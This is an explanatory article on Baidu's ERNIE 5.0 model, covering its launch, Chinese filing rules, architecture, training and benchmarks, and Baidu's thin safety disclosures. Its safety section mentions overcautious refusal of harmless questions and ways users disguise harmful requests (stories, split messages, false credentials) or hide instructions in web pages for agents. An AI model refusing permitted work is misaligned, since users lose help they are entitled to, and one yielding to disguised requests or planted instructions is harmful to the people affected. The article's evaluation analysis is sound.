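# Baidu's ERNIE 5.0: The November 2025 Launch, the February 2026 Technical Report and Their Treatment of Safety

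## What Baidu announced, and the rules it released the model under

ERNIE 5.0, called Wenxin 5.0 in Chinese, is a large AI model from Baidu, the Chinese internet company best known for its search engine. Baidu calls the model "omni-modal" because it can both take in and produce text, images, audio and video. Baidu showed a preview and opened it to the public on 13 November 2025 at Baidu World, its yearly showcase in Beijing, and released the full version on 22 January 2026. The ERNIE Team's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes how Baidu built and tested the model, followed on 4 February.

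Baidu has called its language models ERNIE since 2019. The public uses them through a chatbot, ERNIE Bot, and businesses pay for access through a cloud platform, Qianfan. The day after the preview, Taipei Times reported that Baidu had quickly lost its early lead over other Chinese developers, and that ByteDance now led in AI apps and Alibaba in open models. Developers of open models publish the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run, alter and test the model without asking the developer. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, once predicted that closed models would come out ahead, but he opened the ERNIE models after the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival with open weights.

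Baidu went back to withholding its model weights with ERNIE 5.0. DoNews' *Baidu Wenxin* page dates the next version, ERNIE 5.1, to 9 May 2026. ifanr's *Baidu Formally Open-Sources ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reports that Baidu released the weights of that smaller model on 24 November 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### The November preview

In its press release for the event, Baidu (2025) described ERNIE 5.0 as a model that "jointly models text, images, audio, and videos" from the ground up. It said the model was particularly strong at understanding mixed media, following instructions, creative writing, factual reasoning, agentic planning (working out the steps of a task and carrying them through) and tool use (calling on other software, such as a search engine). The release gives no scores for these claims, no parameter count and no information about the model's safety.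 It covers ERNIE 5.0 in one short section, alongside items on robotaxi mileage, a redesigned search page, digital avatars for livestreamers and an app builder.

That order of priorities fits what Li argued on stage. Chipmakers take most of the money in AI today, which Li called unhealthy and unsustainable. Taipei Times quoted Li as saying that models should generate ten times the value and applications a hundred times. If Li was measuring both against chips, applications would be worth only ten times as much as models, but in Baidu's release they create a hundred times the value of foundation models. The English versions of another line also differ. Baidu has Li calling AI agents the most significant applications, while Taipei Times has "Intelligence itself is the greatest application". Baidu's wording supports selling agents and the newspaper's supports building better models, so it is unclear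 how far Li meant to rank applications above models. Baidu presented ERNIE 5.0 itself at the end of a three-hour demonstration of other products.

Baidu's slides compared ERNIE 5.0 Preview with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 (High), meaning GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that ERNIE matched or beat both in multimodal reasoning, document understanding and questions about images. Baidu's clearest claims of a lead were on OCRBench, DocVQA and ChartQA, which test whether a model can read text in images, answer questions about documents and interpret charts. Taipei Times, however, wrote that Baidu's model "rarely had the highest score". Both accounts can be right, because the slides also covered language and audio, where Baidu's claims were more modest. ERNIE could have led on documents and charts but trailed on most of the other tests.

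Another claim, reported by VentureBeat, is that ERNIE tied or exceeded Google's Veo 3 in image generation on an internal evaluation that Baidu based on GenEval. This is hard to interpret because Veo 3 generates video and GenEval tests still images.

Baidu also offered ERNIE 5.0 Preview 1022, a variant tuned for text. In Baidu's internal evaluations, this variant came close to the best English-language models and beat them in Chinese. Its strong text results are not evidence about the general preview, which handled all four media, so it matters which model each launch claim describes.

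Outsiders could check very little of this. VentureBeat noted that Baidu had not released full benchmark details or raw scores. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the "competitive" results on two audio tests, MM-AU and TUT2017, came without specific metrics, and listed the training data and methods as undisclosed. Baidu disclosed more about ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, a much smaller open model it had released two days earlier. The newsletter reported that this model scored 87.1% on ChartQA, against 78.2% for GPT-5 and 76.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 858 on OCRBench, slightly below Gemini's 866.

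Baidu offered ERNIE 5.0 only through ERNIE Bot and Qianfan. On Qianfan it charged by the token, the unit a model reads and predicts, such as a piece of a word or a code for part of an image or sound. VentureBeat reported a price of $0.85 per million input tokens and $3.40 per million output tokens. That was about seven and a half times the price of ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and the same as a coding model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5.1, which it had released hours before Baidu's event. A single request to ERNIE 5.0 could hold up to 128,000 tokens and a reply up to 64,000.

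### The January release and the 2.4-trillion figure

Coverage of the full release led with the model's size. Zheng (2026), in *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot*, and The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it* both gave it as 2.4 trillion parameters. Fan (2025), in *Baidu advances AI with new Kunlun chips and Ernie 5.0 model*, had already reported that figure on the day of the preview, although Baidu left it out of the English press release. The ERNIE Team describes the model's size only as "trillion-parameter" in the abstract of the technical report.

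ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token to only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, told reporters in January that less than 3% of the parameters are active at a time. That is fewer than 72 billion of the 2.4 trillion total. The active count is a better guide to the computing each token takes, while the total indicates how much the model can store. Neither number can be compared with figures for the American models on Baidu's slides because, as The Stack noted, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not give parameter counts for their recent closed models. Outside estimates range from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion.

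In January, Zheng also reported that 835 experts had helped develop the model. They came from industries such as finance, healthcare and energy, and from academic subjects ranging from physics to philosophy. They advised on knowledge, judged the quality of outputs and corrected professional content, and Baidu credited them with improving the model's logical rigour, depth, creative quality and "alignment of values". Zheng did not specify which values Baidu meant or how it checked that the model had adopted them.

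The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* noted at the time of the release that Baidu had published no weights, technical report or detailed description. The technical report appeared thirteen days after the full version opened to the public.

### Three kinds of document

AI developers describe their models in several kinds of document, and it matters which kind a claim comes from. A press release is publicity for customers, journalists and investors. The developer chooses which claims to include and doesn't have to give any methods or numbers.

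In a technical report, a developer explains to other researchers how it built a model and how the model scores, with enough detail for a specialist to judge the engineering. The ERNIE Team describes the architecture, the two main phases of training, the computing infrastructure and the benchmark results. The first phase, pre-training, uses by far the most data. In it, the model learns to predict tokens from a huge body of material. This produces the base model, which can continue a text fluently but has had little training in how to respond to a person's request. The second phase, post-training, shapes its responses. The ERNIE Team describes using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Developers usually do most of their work on refusals in post-training,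 so a reader would look there first for safety methods.

In a system card, a developer sets out what could go wrong with a model, how it tested for those risks and which safeguards it added. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 is a fair comparison, since Baidu compared ERNIE 5.0 with that model. OpenAI reports how often GPT-5 produced forbidden content, how well it resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals), and how often it invented facts or deceived users. It describes red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company tried to make the model behave harmfully. It also explains why it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, a classification that triggered extra safeguards. The developer writes the system card and decides what to include, but doing so commits it to specific tests and results that other people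 can try to reproduce.

### What Chinese rules required

Chinese regulation does call for safety testing of public chatbots. The results go to the authorities, though, and the public sees little of them.

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued jointly with six other national bodies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover any service that offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, which plainly includes ERNIE Bot. They exempt companies that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public there.

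"Safety" in these rules is broader and more political than in an American system card. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion of state power or separatism, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, as well as false and harmful information. It also requires providers to take effective steps against discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age, health and other traits, starting with the choice of training data.

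A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Guangzhou city government's *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large-Model Filing and Registration* describes two filings. For the first, which covers the algorithm, the company submits a safety self-assessment and other papers no later than ten working days after the service starts. For the second, which covers the large model, the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration passes the application to the national office, which publishes a filing number if it approves the model. A company that builds a public service on another company's filed model, for instance through paid access of the kind Qianfan sells, has a lighter duty to register.

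Despite its name, "filing" works in practice as a permit. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes how a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant needed a recommendation from Beijing and then had to pass review by several national authorities before it could operate. By 11 November 2025, 163 models in Beijing alone had passed filing. The national total at the end of June was 439, with another 233 services listed under the lighter registration process, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

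The testing follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which came into force on 1 November 2025, twelve days before Baidu's preview. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025), as the standard is called in English, has chapters on training data, the model and protective measures, and a long appendix on assessment methods. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it has no legal force by itself, but it describes what a satisfactory assessment involves. Its forerunner, TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set numerical targets: a model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Chinese developers preparing a filing have therefore had good reason to measure refusal rates, whether or not they publish them.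 It is uncertain how strictly the authorities hold companies to the standard. In a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University doubts that the tougher provisions are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

The Interim Measures require providers to label generated images and video. Separate labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, extend this duty to text and audio, and require both a visible or audible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. ERNIE 5.0 produces all four media, so both sets of rules apply to it.

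The filing lists, by contrast, show the public only that a model passed and its filing number, without the assessment, the test questions or the refusal rates. Jiemian News's *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* names Baidu in the first batch of eleven approvals. In *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, Fan (2023) reported that ERNIE Bot opened to the general public on 31 August 2023.

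No separate filing for ERNIE 5.0 is publicly known. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records that the regulator published its list for September and October 2025 two days before the preview. The missing entry does not show that Baidu broke a rule, because the measures regulate services, ERNIE Bot already had approval, and providers can amend an existing filing. Baidu may have added the new model to its existing filing. If it did, the regulator may hold a safety assessment of ERNIE 5.0 that nobody outside has seen. It is also possible that no new assessment of this version exists.

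## How ERNIE 5.0 is built, trained and scored

ERNIE 5.0 converts all its input into tokens and generates all its output as tokens. It is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each step of its output from what came before. Language models have long worked this way with text. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, Baidu extended the method to images, video and sound, and trained the model on all four kinds of data from the start. The more conventional approach is to train a language model first and add components for vision and audio afterwards.

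### From input to output

Each medium has its own tokenizer, a program that turns raw text, pixels or sound waves into tokens. Every token has three position numbers, for time, height and width. In a video, these numbers identify the frame and the position within it. Text and sound have no height or width, so each of their tokens uses its place in the sequence for all three numbers. One network can then handle a sequence that mixes all four media.

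A router picks a few experts for each token. It receives no label for the token's medium, and Baidu reserved no experts for any particular medium. The model uses under 3% of its parameters for each token, which reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may be routed to any of the other experts. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.4 terabytes.

Baidu then looked at where the router had sent the tokens. Some experts served all four media, while others worked almost entirely on one. To measure how evenly the work was spread, Baidu used normalised entropy:

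NE = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ) / log(N)

Here N is the number of experts and pᵢ is the share of tokens that goes to expert i. The result is 1 if every expert gets an equal share and 0 if one expert gets everything. Text tokens were spread almost evenly across experts in almost every layer, while sound and the generation of images and video relied on fewer experts. The experts that the model used most for understanding images also overlapped little with those it used most for generating them. Training therefore partly divided a pool of experts that was designed to be shared. Baidu reasonably takes this as a sign that the router learned the structure of the media by itself. However, usage counts can't show whether sharing the pool improved the model. That would take a comparison with a similar model that has separate experts for each medium.

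The model predicts text one token at a time. For an image, it starts with a coarse version and adds detail in stages, or scales, predicting all the tokens of one scale together. *VideoAR* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Baidu's ERNIE Team, gives the prediction as P(Rₖ | R₁, …, Rₖ₋₁, Ψ), where Rₖ is the detail that scale k adds and Ψ is the text prompt. For video, the model finishes one frame from coarse to fine and then predicts the next from the frames before it, treating an image as a video with one frame.

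Errors pile up in this scheme because the model sees correct earlier frames in training but its own imperfect ones in use. Baidu therefore deliberately damages the training data. Each visual token is a string of bits, and Baidu flips some of them at random while still training the model to predict the correct tokens. In VideoAR, Ji and colleagues flip more bits in later frames, and start each frame with at least as much damage as the previous one ended with. They also hide some earlier frames at random. VideoAR improved the best result for an autoregressive model on UCF-101, a standard set of video clips, from 99.5 to 88.6 (lower is better), with less than a tenth as many generation steps. VideoAR is a separate and much smaller model, so this result supports the method but does not measure ERNIE 5.0's performance.

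The sound tokenizer represents audio 12.5 times a second, each time with several layered codes. The first code mostly captures what a speaker is saying. Baidu trained it to match the internal output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The later codes add progressively finer acoustic detail, such as the timbre of a voice. Giving each code its own position would make the sequence very long, so the model adds the codes from each time step together into one input token. Ten seconds of speech therefore takes up 125 positions, regardless of the number of codes. To produce audio, the upper layers of the network predict the codes in order, and each prediction feeds into the next.

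High-resolution images and videos need too many tokens to train on efficiently, so ERNIE 5.0 generates a low-resolution version and passes it to a diffusion model for refinement. Diffusion models, which most video generators use, produce a picture by removing noise in steps. Baidu trained this one separately, on pairs of degraded and sharp images and videos. Because the main model produces the content and layout but a second model of a different type adds the fine visual detail, Baidu's description of ERNIE 5.0 as a "unified autoregressive model" needs qualifying.

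### Elastic training

Baidu says it pre-trained ERNIE 5.0 on "trillions" of text tokens and multimodal items, after filtering out low-quality, duplicate and unsafe material, but it gives no total. For a later model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, Baidu gave a figure of 33.5 trillion tokens, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). Baidu first trained ERNIE 5.0 on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, then extended them to 32,000 and 128,000. At launch, the limit on a single request was also 128,000 tokens.

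A model this large is too expensive for many uses, so developers usually make smaller versions afterwards, by cutting parts out or by training a small model to imitate the large one. They repeat this work for each size. With elastic training, Baidu trains the smaller versions inside the large one during a single pre-training run. Part of the time, the model runs with some layers missing. At other times, the router can choose only from a random subset of the experts, or sends each token to fewer experts than usual. Dropping layers or experts reduces the memory the model needs, while using fewer experts per token only makes it faster.

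Baidu used the full setting 80% of the time for the number of experts, and also for the number active per token. In describing its method, Baidu says it used all the layers 75% of the time, but in its account of the experiments it gives 80% and calls that consistent with ERNIE 5.0. If the three choices were independent, the complete model trained for only 48% of the time using the first figure (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 51% using the second.

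*Elastic MoE* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Baidu researchers co-wrote, gave reason to think a model needs this practice. It found that ordinary mixture-of-experts models got worse quickly when they used even slightly more experts per token than in training, because the experts had not learned to work together in those combinations. This is only indirect support, since the paper tested raising the number of experts and ERNIE 5.0's training lowers it.

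Baidu tested each kind of elasticity on a small model with 3.2 billion parameters. The scores are validation losses, which measure how well a model predicts text it did not train on. A lower loss means better prediction.

| What Baidu reduced | Ordinary training, full model | Elastic training, full model | Elastic training, reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, from 16 to 12 | 1.945 | 1.941 | 2.137 |
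| Experts, from 64 to 32 | 1.957 | 1.964 | 2.218 |
| Experts per token, from 8 to 4, 2 or 1 | 1.945 | 1.969 | 1.971, 2.003 or 2.175 |

Using four experts per token instead of eight barely hurts performance, and using two hurts it only a little. Removing half of the experts from the model does more harm, raising the loss by 0.254. If Baidu used natural logarithms, as is usual, the reduced model gives the correct next token about 22% less probability on average. The effect is larger than Baidu's description of it as minor suggests.

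Baidu also concludes that dropping layers slightly improved the full model, because its loss fell from 1.945 to 1.941. That drop is too small to mean much, since the loss under ordinary training varies by three times as much between experiments. It is 1.945 in two of them and 1.957 in the third, and Baidu describes only one small model and doesn't explain the difference. The small model was also much less sparse than ERNIE 5.0, with about 14% of its parameters active, so its results may not carry over.

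The more relevant test used a large experimental model called ERNIE 5.0-Exp. When it used a quarter of the usual experts per token, it produced text more than 15% faster, but its average score over seven tests fell from 75.55 to 74.43. Baidu then reduced the number of layers, experts and experts per token together. The resulting sub-model had 35.8% of the full model's total parameters and 53.7% of its active parameters, and averaged 75.17.

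The sub-model's average score is only 0.38 points lower with almost two-thirds fewer parameters, which is striking, but the results vary by test. It lost 2.4 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench and 2.1 on TAU2-Bench, which tests agents, and gained on three of the four image tests. It also went through its own training after pre-training, so the scores don't measure how well it performs straight out of pre-training. None of these experiments includes a model of the smaller size trained from scratch, so they don't show whether elastic training is a better way to get one.

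Baidu has since used the method to make a product, ERNIE 5.1. The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* reports that Baidu extracted it from ERNIE 5.0 and that it has about a third of the total parameters and half the active ones. Baidu put its pre-training cost at 6% of what comparable models need. That figure makes sense only if it excludes the cost of training ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu had already paid.

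### Post-training

Baidu first trains ERNIE 5.0 by supervised fine-tuning on examples that include long chains of reasoning. It then uses reinforcement learning in several stages, which combine reasoning, agent tasks and instruction following. A "unified verifier", which Baidu extended from earlier work, scores the model's answers in all these areas. Baidu calls the verifier's scores accurate and consistent but does not explain the scoring criteria.

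Most of the details Baidu gives are about keeping this process fast and stable. Generating answers takes more than 90% of the time in reinforcement learning, and a few very long answers can delay a whole batch. Baidu uses a replay buffer so that the model can start on later questions while the slow answers finish. Training still follows the original order of the questions, so that short, easy ones aren't used early.

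A second problem is that the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Baidu's clipping method ignores individual tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. An earlier version discarded whole answers and made training unstable. Once the model answers a question reliably and with little variation, a masking method gives that question less weight in further training.

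Very hard questions need something else. If every attempt fails, all of them get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. Baidu therefore attaches the opening part of a worked line of reasoning to the question, as a hint, and shortens it over time. The share of the reasoning that the model sees is:

p = p_initial · exp(−γ · t · pass_initial)

Here p_initial is the starting share, t is the number of training steps so far, and γ sets how fast the hints shrink. pass_initial is the model's success rate on that question before reinforcement learning began, measured as the chance that at least one of several attempts is right.

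In an invented example, p_initial is 0.5 and γ is 0.01. After 200 steps, a question with an initial pass rate of 0.5 comes with 18% of the reasoning, because 0.5 × exp(−1) is 0.18. A harder question, with an initial pass rate of 0.1, still comes with 41%. If the starting model never solved the question, pass_initial is zero, so the exponential stays at 1 and the hint stays at 50%.

Under the formula as printed, then, hints never fade for a question that the starting model never solves. Yet Baidu introduced the method for these questions, and it writes that training moves the model to "full self-exploration". It also writes that hints shrink as the model improves, but the formula uses only the starting rate and the time elapsed, not current performance. Baidu may have set a minimum pass rate or a cut-off date for hints and left it out of the paper.

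### Baidu's scores

Baidu ran the comparisons in its own test system, ERNIE-Eval, and published them in February 2026. Leading models have improved a good deal since then. The Decoder reported that by May, ERNIE 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had both scored above 99% with tools on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics contest. No model in Baidu's February table scored above 95% on the 2025 edition.

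Baidu writes that ERNIE 5.0 "consistently matches or outperforms" DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (High) on most tests of general reasoning, mathematics and coding. Ten rows of its table cover these subjects. MMLU-Pro, HLE and GPQA-Diamond test academic knowledge and reasoning, and AIME and HMMT are mathematics contests. The next three rows are programming tests, and the last two cover logic puzzles and mixed reasoning problems.

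| Test | ERNIE 5.0 | GPT-5 (High) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.80 | 87.10 | 85.00 | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| HLE | 25.81 | 24.80 | 25.10 | 21.60 | 37.50 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.36 | 85.70 | 82.40 | 86.40 | 91.90 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.06 | 94.60 | 93.10 | 88.00 | 95.00 |
| HMMT 2025 | 79.58 | 93.30 | 86.67 | 81.20 | 93.33 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 76.21 | 81.70 | 81.06 | 72.90 | 86.34 |
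| HumanEval+ | 94.48 | 92.70 | 90.80 | 94.50 | 95.12 |
| MBPP+ | 82.54 | 83.10 | 81.48 | 73.80 | 86.21 |
| ZebraLogic | 96.50 | 98.80 | 97.60 | 92.90 | 95.50 |
| BBEH | 66.63 | 69.00 | 67.04 | 68.80 | 78.80 |

The claim is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but does not hold for the other two rivals, GPT-5 (High) and DeepSeek. ERNIE 5.0 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the ten tests and is within 0.04 points of it on two more, which is close enough to count as a match. It beats GPT-5 on three tests and DeepSeek on four. Counting any deficit of less than a point as a match raises those totals to only four and five.

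Baidu concedes a "moderate gap" to Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning tests. "Moderate" understates it, since ERNIE's error rate on HMMT is about three times Gemini's.

ERNIE 5.0 is much stronger at answering factual questions and following instructions. It scored 74.01 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, against 69.33 for Gemini 3 Pro and 51.30 for GPT-5. On Multi-IF, which tests whether a model keeps following instructions over several turns and in several languages, it scored 85.56, and Gemini 3 Pro came second with 81.15. ERNIE has the top score on six of the 21 language tests in the table, and Gemini 3 Pro has the top score on eleven.

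ERNIE's weakness in reasoning may come from its post-training. Before post-training, ERNIE led the base models of DeepSeek and Kimi K2, another Chinese model with open weights, on 19 of 22 tests. It was seven points ahead of DeepSeek on both MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. After post-training, it was one point behind on MMLU-Pro and five behind on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek probably gained more from post-training than Baidu did, although base-model scores depend heavily on how the tester words the prompts.

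The February scores support Baidu's main November claims about images. ERNIE 5.0 beats GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on OCRBench, DocVQA and ChartQA, the three document and chart tests on Baidu's slides, but Gemini 3 Pro overtook it on OCRBench and ChartQA. ERNIE leads on two of the 22 image and video understanding tests, one of them by 0.01 points. It trails all three American models on every video test.

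In the technical report, Baidu also clears up November's odd comparison with Veo 3 on a test of still images by comparing the two models on VBench, a video test. Veo 3 scores slightly higher overall, at 85.06 to ERNIE's 84.20, though ERNIE is better at matching the prompt and worse on visual quality. On GenEval, the still-image test, ERNIE scored 90.1, just below the 91.0 of Alibaba's Qwen-Image.

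Results on audio are more uneven. ERNIE got 0.31% of words wrong on AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, about half the rate of the next best model. On WenetSpeech, another Mandarin set, it made clearly more errors than Qwen3-Omni. Post-training also made some spoken conversation worse. On SD-QA, a test of spoken questions, the score fell from 86.44 for the base model to 77.58. On CommonEval, it fell from 4.39 to 3.74, the lowest of any model in the comparison. Baidu does not discuss either drop. According to The Decoder, Baidu did address a problem of this kind with ERNIE 5.1. It calls the problem the "seesaw effect", in which training in one skill can damage another. Baidu trained separate specialist models for code, reasoning and agent tasks, then trained a single model to learn from all of them.

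## What Baidu's documents say about safety

Baidu's press release for the November preview does not contain the word "safety", even in the passage on driverless taxis. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* has slightly more, with a clause on filtering the training data and a row of refusal scores in a table of audio results. Baidu gives no details of the filtering and never discusses the refusal scores.

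### The filtering clause

Baidu ends its description of the pre-training data by saying that "heuristic and model-based filters remove low-quality and unsafe content". Developers commonly use both kinds of filter because trillions of words are too many for people to review.

A heuristic filter applies fixed rules, such as dropping every page from a list of pornographic websites, or any page on which banned words exceed a set share of the text. Such rules take little computing power but are crude, since a word list that removes abuse can also remove a medical article or a novel. A model-based filter uses a smaller AI model, called a classifier, trained on examples that people labelled safe or unsafe. The classifier scores each item, and the developer discards everything above a chosen threshold. Pictures, sound and video need their own classifiers, or one that reads their captions.

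A stricter threshold removes more unsafe pages but also more harmless ones. If 1% of a million pages are unsafe, a classifier that catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless pages would remove 9,000 unsafe pages and 19,800 harmless ones, and leave 1,000 unsafe pages in the data.

Baidu publishes no thresholds, error rates or figure for how much it removed, so readers can't do this calculation for ERNIE 5.0. It also doesn't define "unsafe" or list any categories, so the word could cover pornography, instructions for making weapons, people's private details or the political content that Chinese rules ban. The definition matters because removing texts on nerve agents would make a model less useful to someone planning a poisoning, while removing texts on banned political subjects would mainly weaken its knowledge of history.

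Baidu credits the "large, diverse and well-filtered dataset" with ERNIE 5.0's strong benchmark results, but doesn't claim that the filtering made the model safer. In its sentence about filters, Baidu also mentions deduplication, the removal of repeated material, as a way to prevent "memorization artifacts". Deduplication could also help privacy, because models are more likely to memorise a name or phone number that appears many times in the training data. Baidu reports no test of whether ERNIE repeats personal data. In this passage, it uses the word "safeguards" only for measures that keep benchmark questions out of the training data.

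Even a thorough filter only reduces what a model learns about a subject. It doesn't teach the model to refuse requests, which models usually learn from examples of refusals or from rewards for refusing.

### The refusal scores

ERNIE 5.0 turns down harmful requests, at least simple ones. The evidence comes from VoiceBench, a set of tests for voice assistants that Baidu used for part of its audio table. One of the tests is built on AdvBench, a collection of written requests for something harmful. To turn these into speech, Chen, Yue and colleagues (*VoiceBench*, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite anything hard to pronounce and Google's text-to-speech program to read the requests aloud, then checked the results by hand. The 520 requests average 12 words and just under five seconds.

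The score is the percentage of requests that a model refuses. Baidu's table labels the row only "AdvBench" and describes the numbers as "accuracy or score", so a reader has to look up VoiceBench to learn what they measure.

| Model | Refusal rate | Requests not refused, out of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 100.00% | 0 |
| LongCat-Flash-Omni | 100.00% | 0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 99.30% | unclear |
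| GPT-4o-Audio | 99.23% | 4 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 99.23% | 4 |
| ERNIE 5.0 base model | 98.65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.46% | 8 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Qwen's 99.30% doesn't match any whole number of refusals out of 520 (516 would give 99.23% and 517 would give 99.42%). Baidu may have taken a rounded average from another source.

These gaps are too small to rank the models. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported a 98.65% refusal rate for GPT-4o-Audio, which is three refusals fewer than in Baidu's table. ERNIE 5.0 and its base model are also three refusals apart. If the 520 requests were a random sample of simple harmful requests, four failures would be consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.2% and 2%, a range that includes Gemini's 1.5%.

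Some models refuse a harmful request when a user types it but comply when the user says it aloud. In the 2024 tests, LLaMA-Omni refused 98% of the typed requests but only 11% of the spoken ones, and VITA's rate fell from 95% to 27%. ERNIE 5.0's score shows that it doesn't have this problem as severely, although Baidu gives no score for the typed version.

The speech in this test was clean and synthetic, however. Chen and colleagues varied the speed, pitch and accent of the voices for ordinary questions, but not for the harmful requests. On a separate set of everyday questions, all six models they compared did worse with real recordings than with synthetic speech. The test therefore doesn't show whether ERNIE would refuse harmful requests as reliably in a noisy room.

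The scoring method is also crude. A program counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a set list, such as "Sorry, I cannot". It would pass a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions, and fail one that steers the user towards help without using a listed phrase. Some of ERNIE's four failures may therefore have been harmless, and some of its 516 refusals may not have been real. Baidu does not publish the replies, so outsiders cannot check.

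A model could also score 100% on AdvBench by refusing everything. China's 2024 filing guidance guarded against this by setting both a target for refusals and a limit on refusing acceptable questions, but AdvBench has no such limit. ERNIE doesn't refuse everything, since it answered 93% of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, another part of VoiceBench. But neither test includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, which are the ones an overcautious model is most likely to wrongly refuse.

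A bigger limitation is that each request asks outright for something harmful, in about a dozen words. A person who wants to misuse a model might instead put the request inside a story, spread it over several messages, write it in code or claim to be a doctor. A model can learn to spot the usual wording of a harmful request and still miss the same aim in another form. Every model in Baidu's table refuses at least 98% of the plain requests, so the test can no longer separate models that are hard to trick from those that are easy to trick. The requests are also in English, so the score is weak evidence about refusals in Chinese, the language of most of ERNIE's users.

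### Why the base model's score is surprising

ERNIE's base model refused 513 of 520 harmful requests, the strangest result in the row. The model had not yet gone through post-training, where developers usually teach refusals, so it might have been expected to answer the requests, continue them or produce unrelated text.

The data filters can't explain this by themselves. The test counts apologies, and a model that had never read about explosives would give poor instructions for making them but wouldn't be especially likely to apologise.

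Three explanations are more likely. The base model may have learned to refuse from the many chatbot conversations now on the internet, some of which include refusals. Baidu may also have mixed example conversations into pre-training, or put sample refusals into the prompt. Baidu states how many worked examples it included in each prompt for its language tests of the base model, but not for the audio tests.

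Another row of the table suggests that the base model already behaved much like an assistant. It scored 71.17 on the spoken version of IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and the finished model scored 72.67. Example conversations in the training data or a helpful prompt could explain this, and either would make the refusals less surprising.

Whatever the cause, the row is poor evidence that post-training made ERNIE 5.0 safer. The model already made nearly all of the refusals before post-training, which added three. Post-training may have improved its handling of disguised requests much more, but Baidu doesn't report testing those.

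### What the technical report leaves out

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* has no section on safety or limitations. The weakness Baidu admits most directly is that ERNIE 5.0 trails Gemini 3 Pro in difficult reasoning, and it promises future work on that.

Baidu does not describe how it taught the finished model to refuse harmful requests, and its account of post-training never mentions them. The verifier that scores the model's answers may penalise harmful ones, but Baidu does not say so. This matters because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded. If the verifier rewarded answers only for being correct and following instructions, training could weaken the base model's existing tendency to refuse. The AdvBench scores suggest that this did not happen with direct harmful requests.

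Baidu reports no red-teaming and no tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Its science and programming benchmarks measure related knowledge, but not whether the model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure or would agree to try. Baidu also tests ERNIE as an agent that browses the web and uses other software, but none of those tests checks whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of the agent.

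System cards often also cover invented facts. Baidu publishes some relevant numbers, but presents them as measures of ability. ERNIE didn't get 26% of SimpleQA questions right, and Baidu doesn't separate wrong answers from admissions that it didn't know. On HallusionBench, which tests whether a model misreads images or sees things that aren't there, ERNIE scored 63.87 and came fourth out of five, behind Gemini 3 Pro in first place with 73.48.

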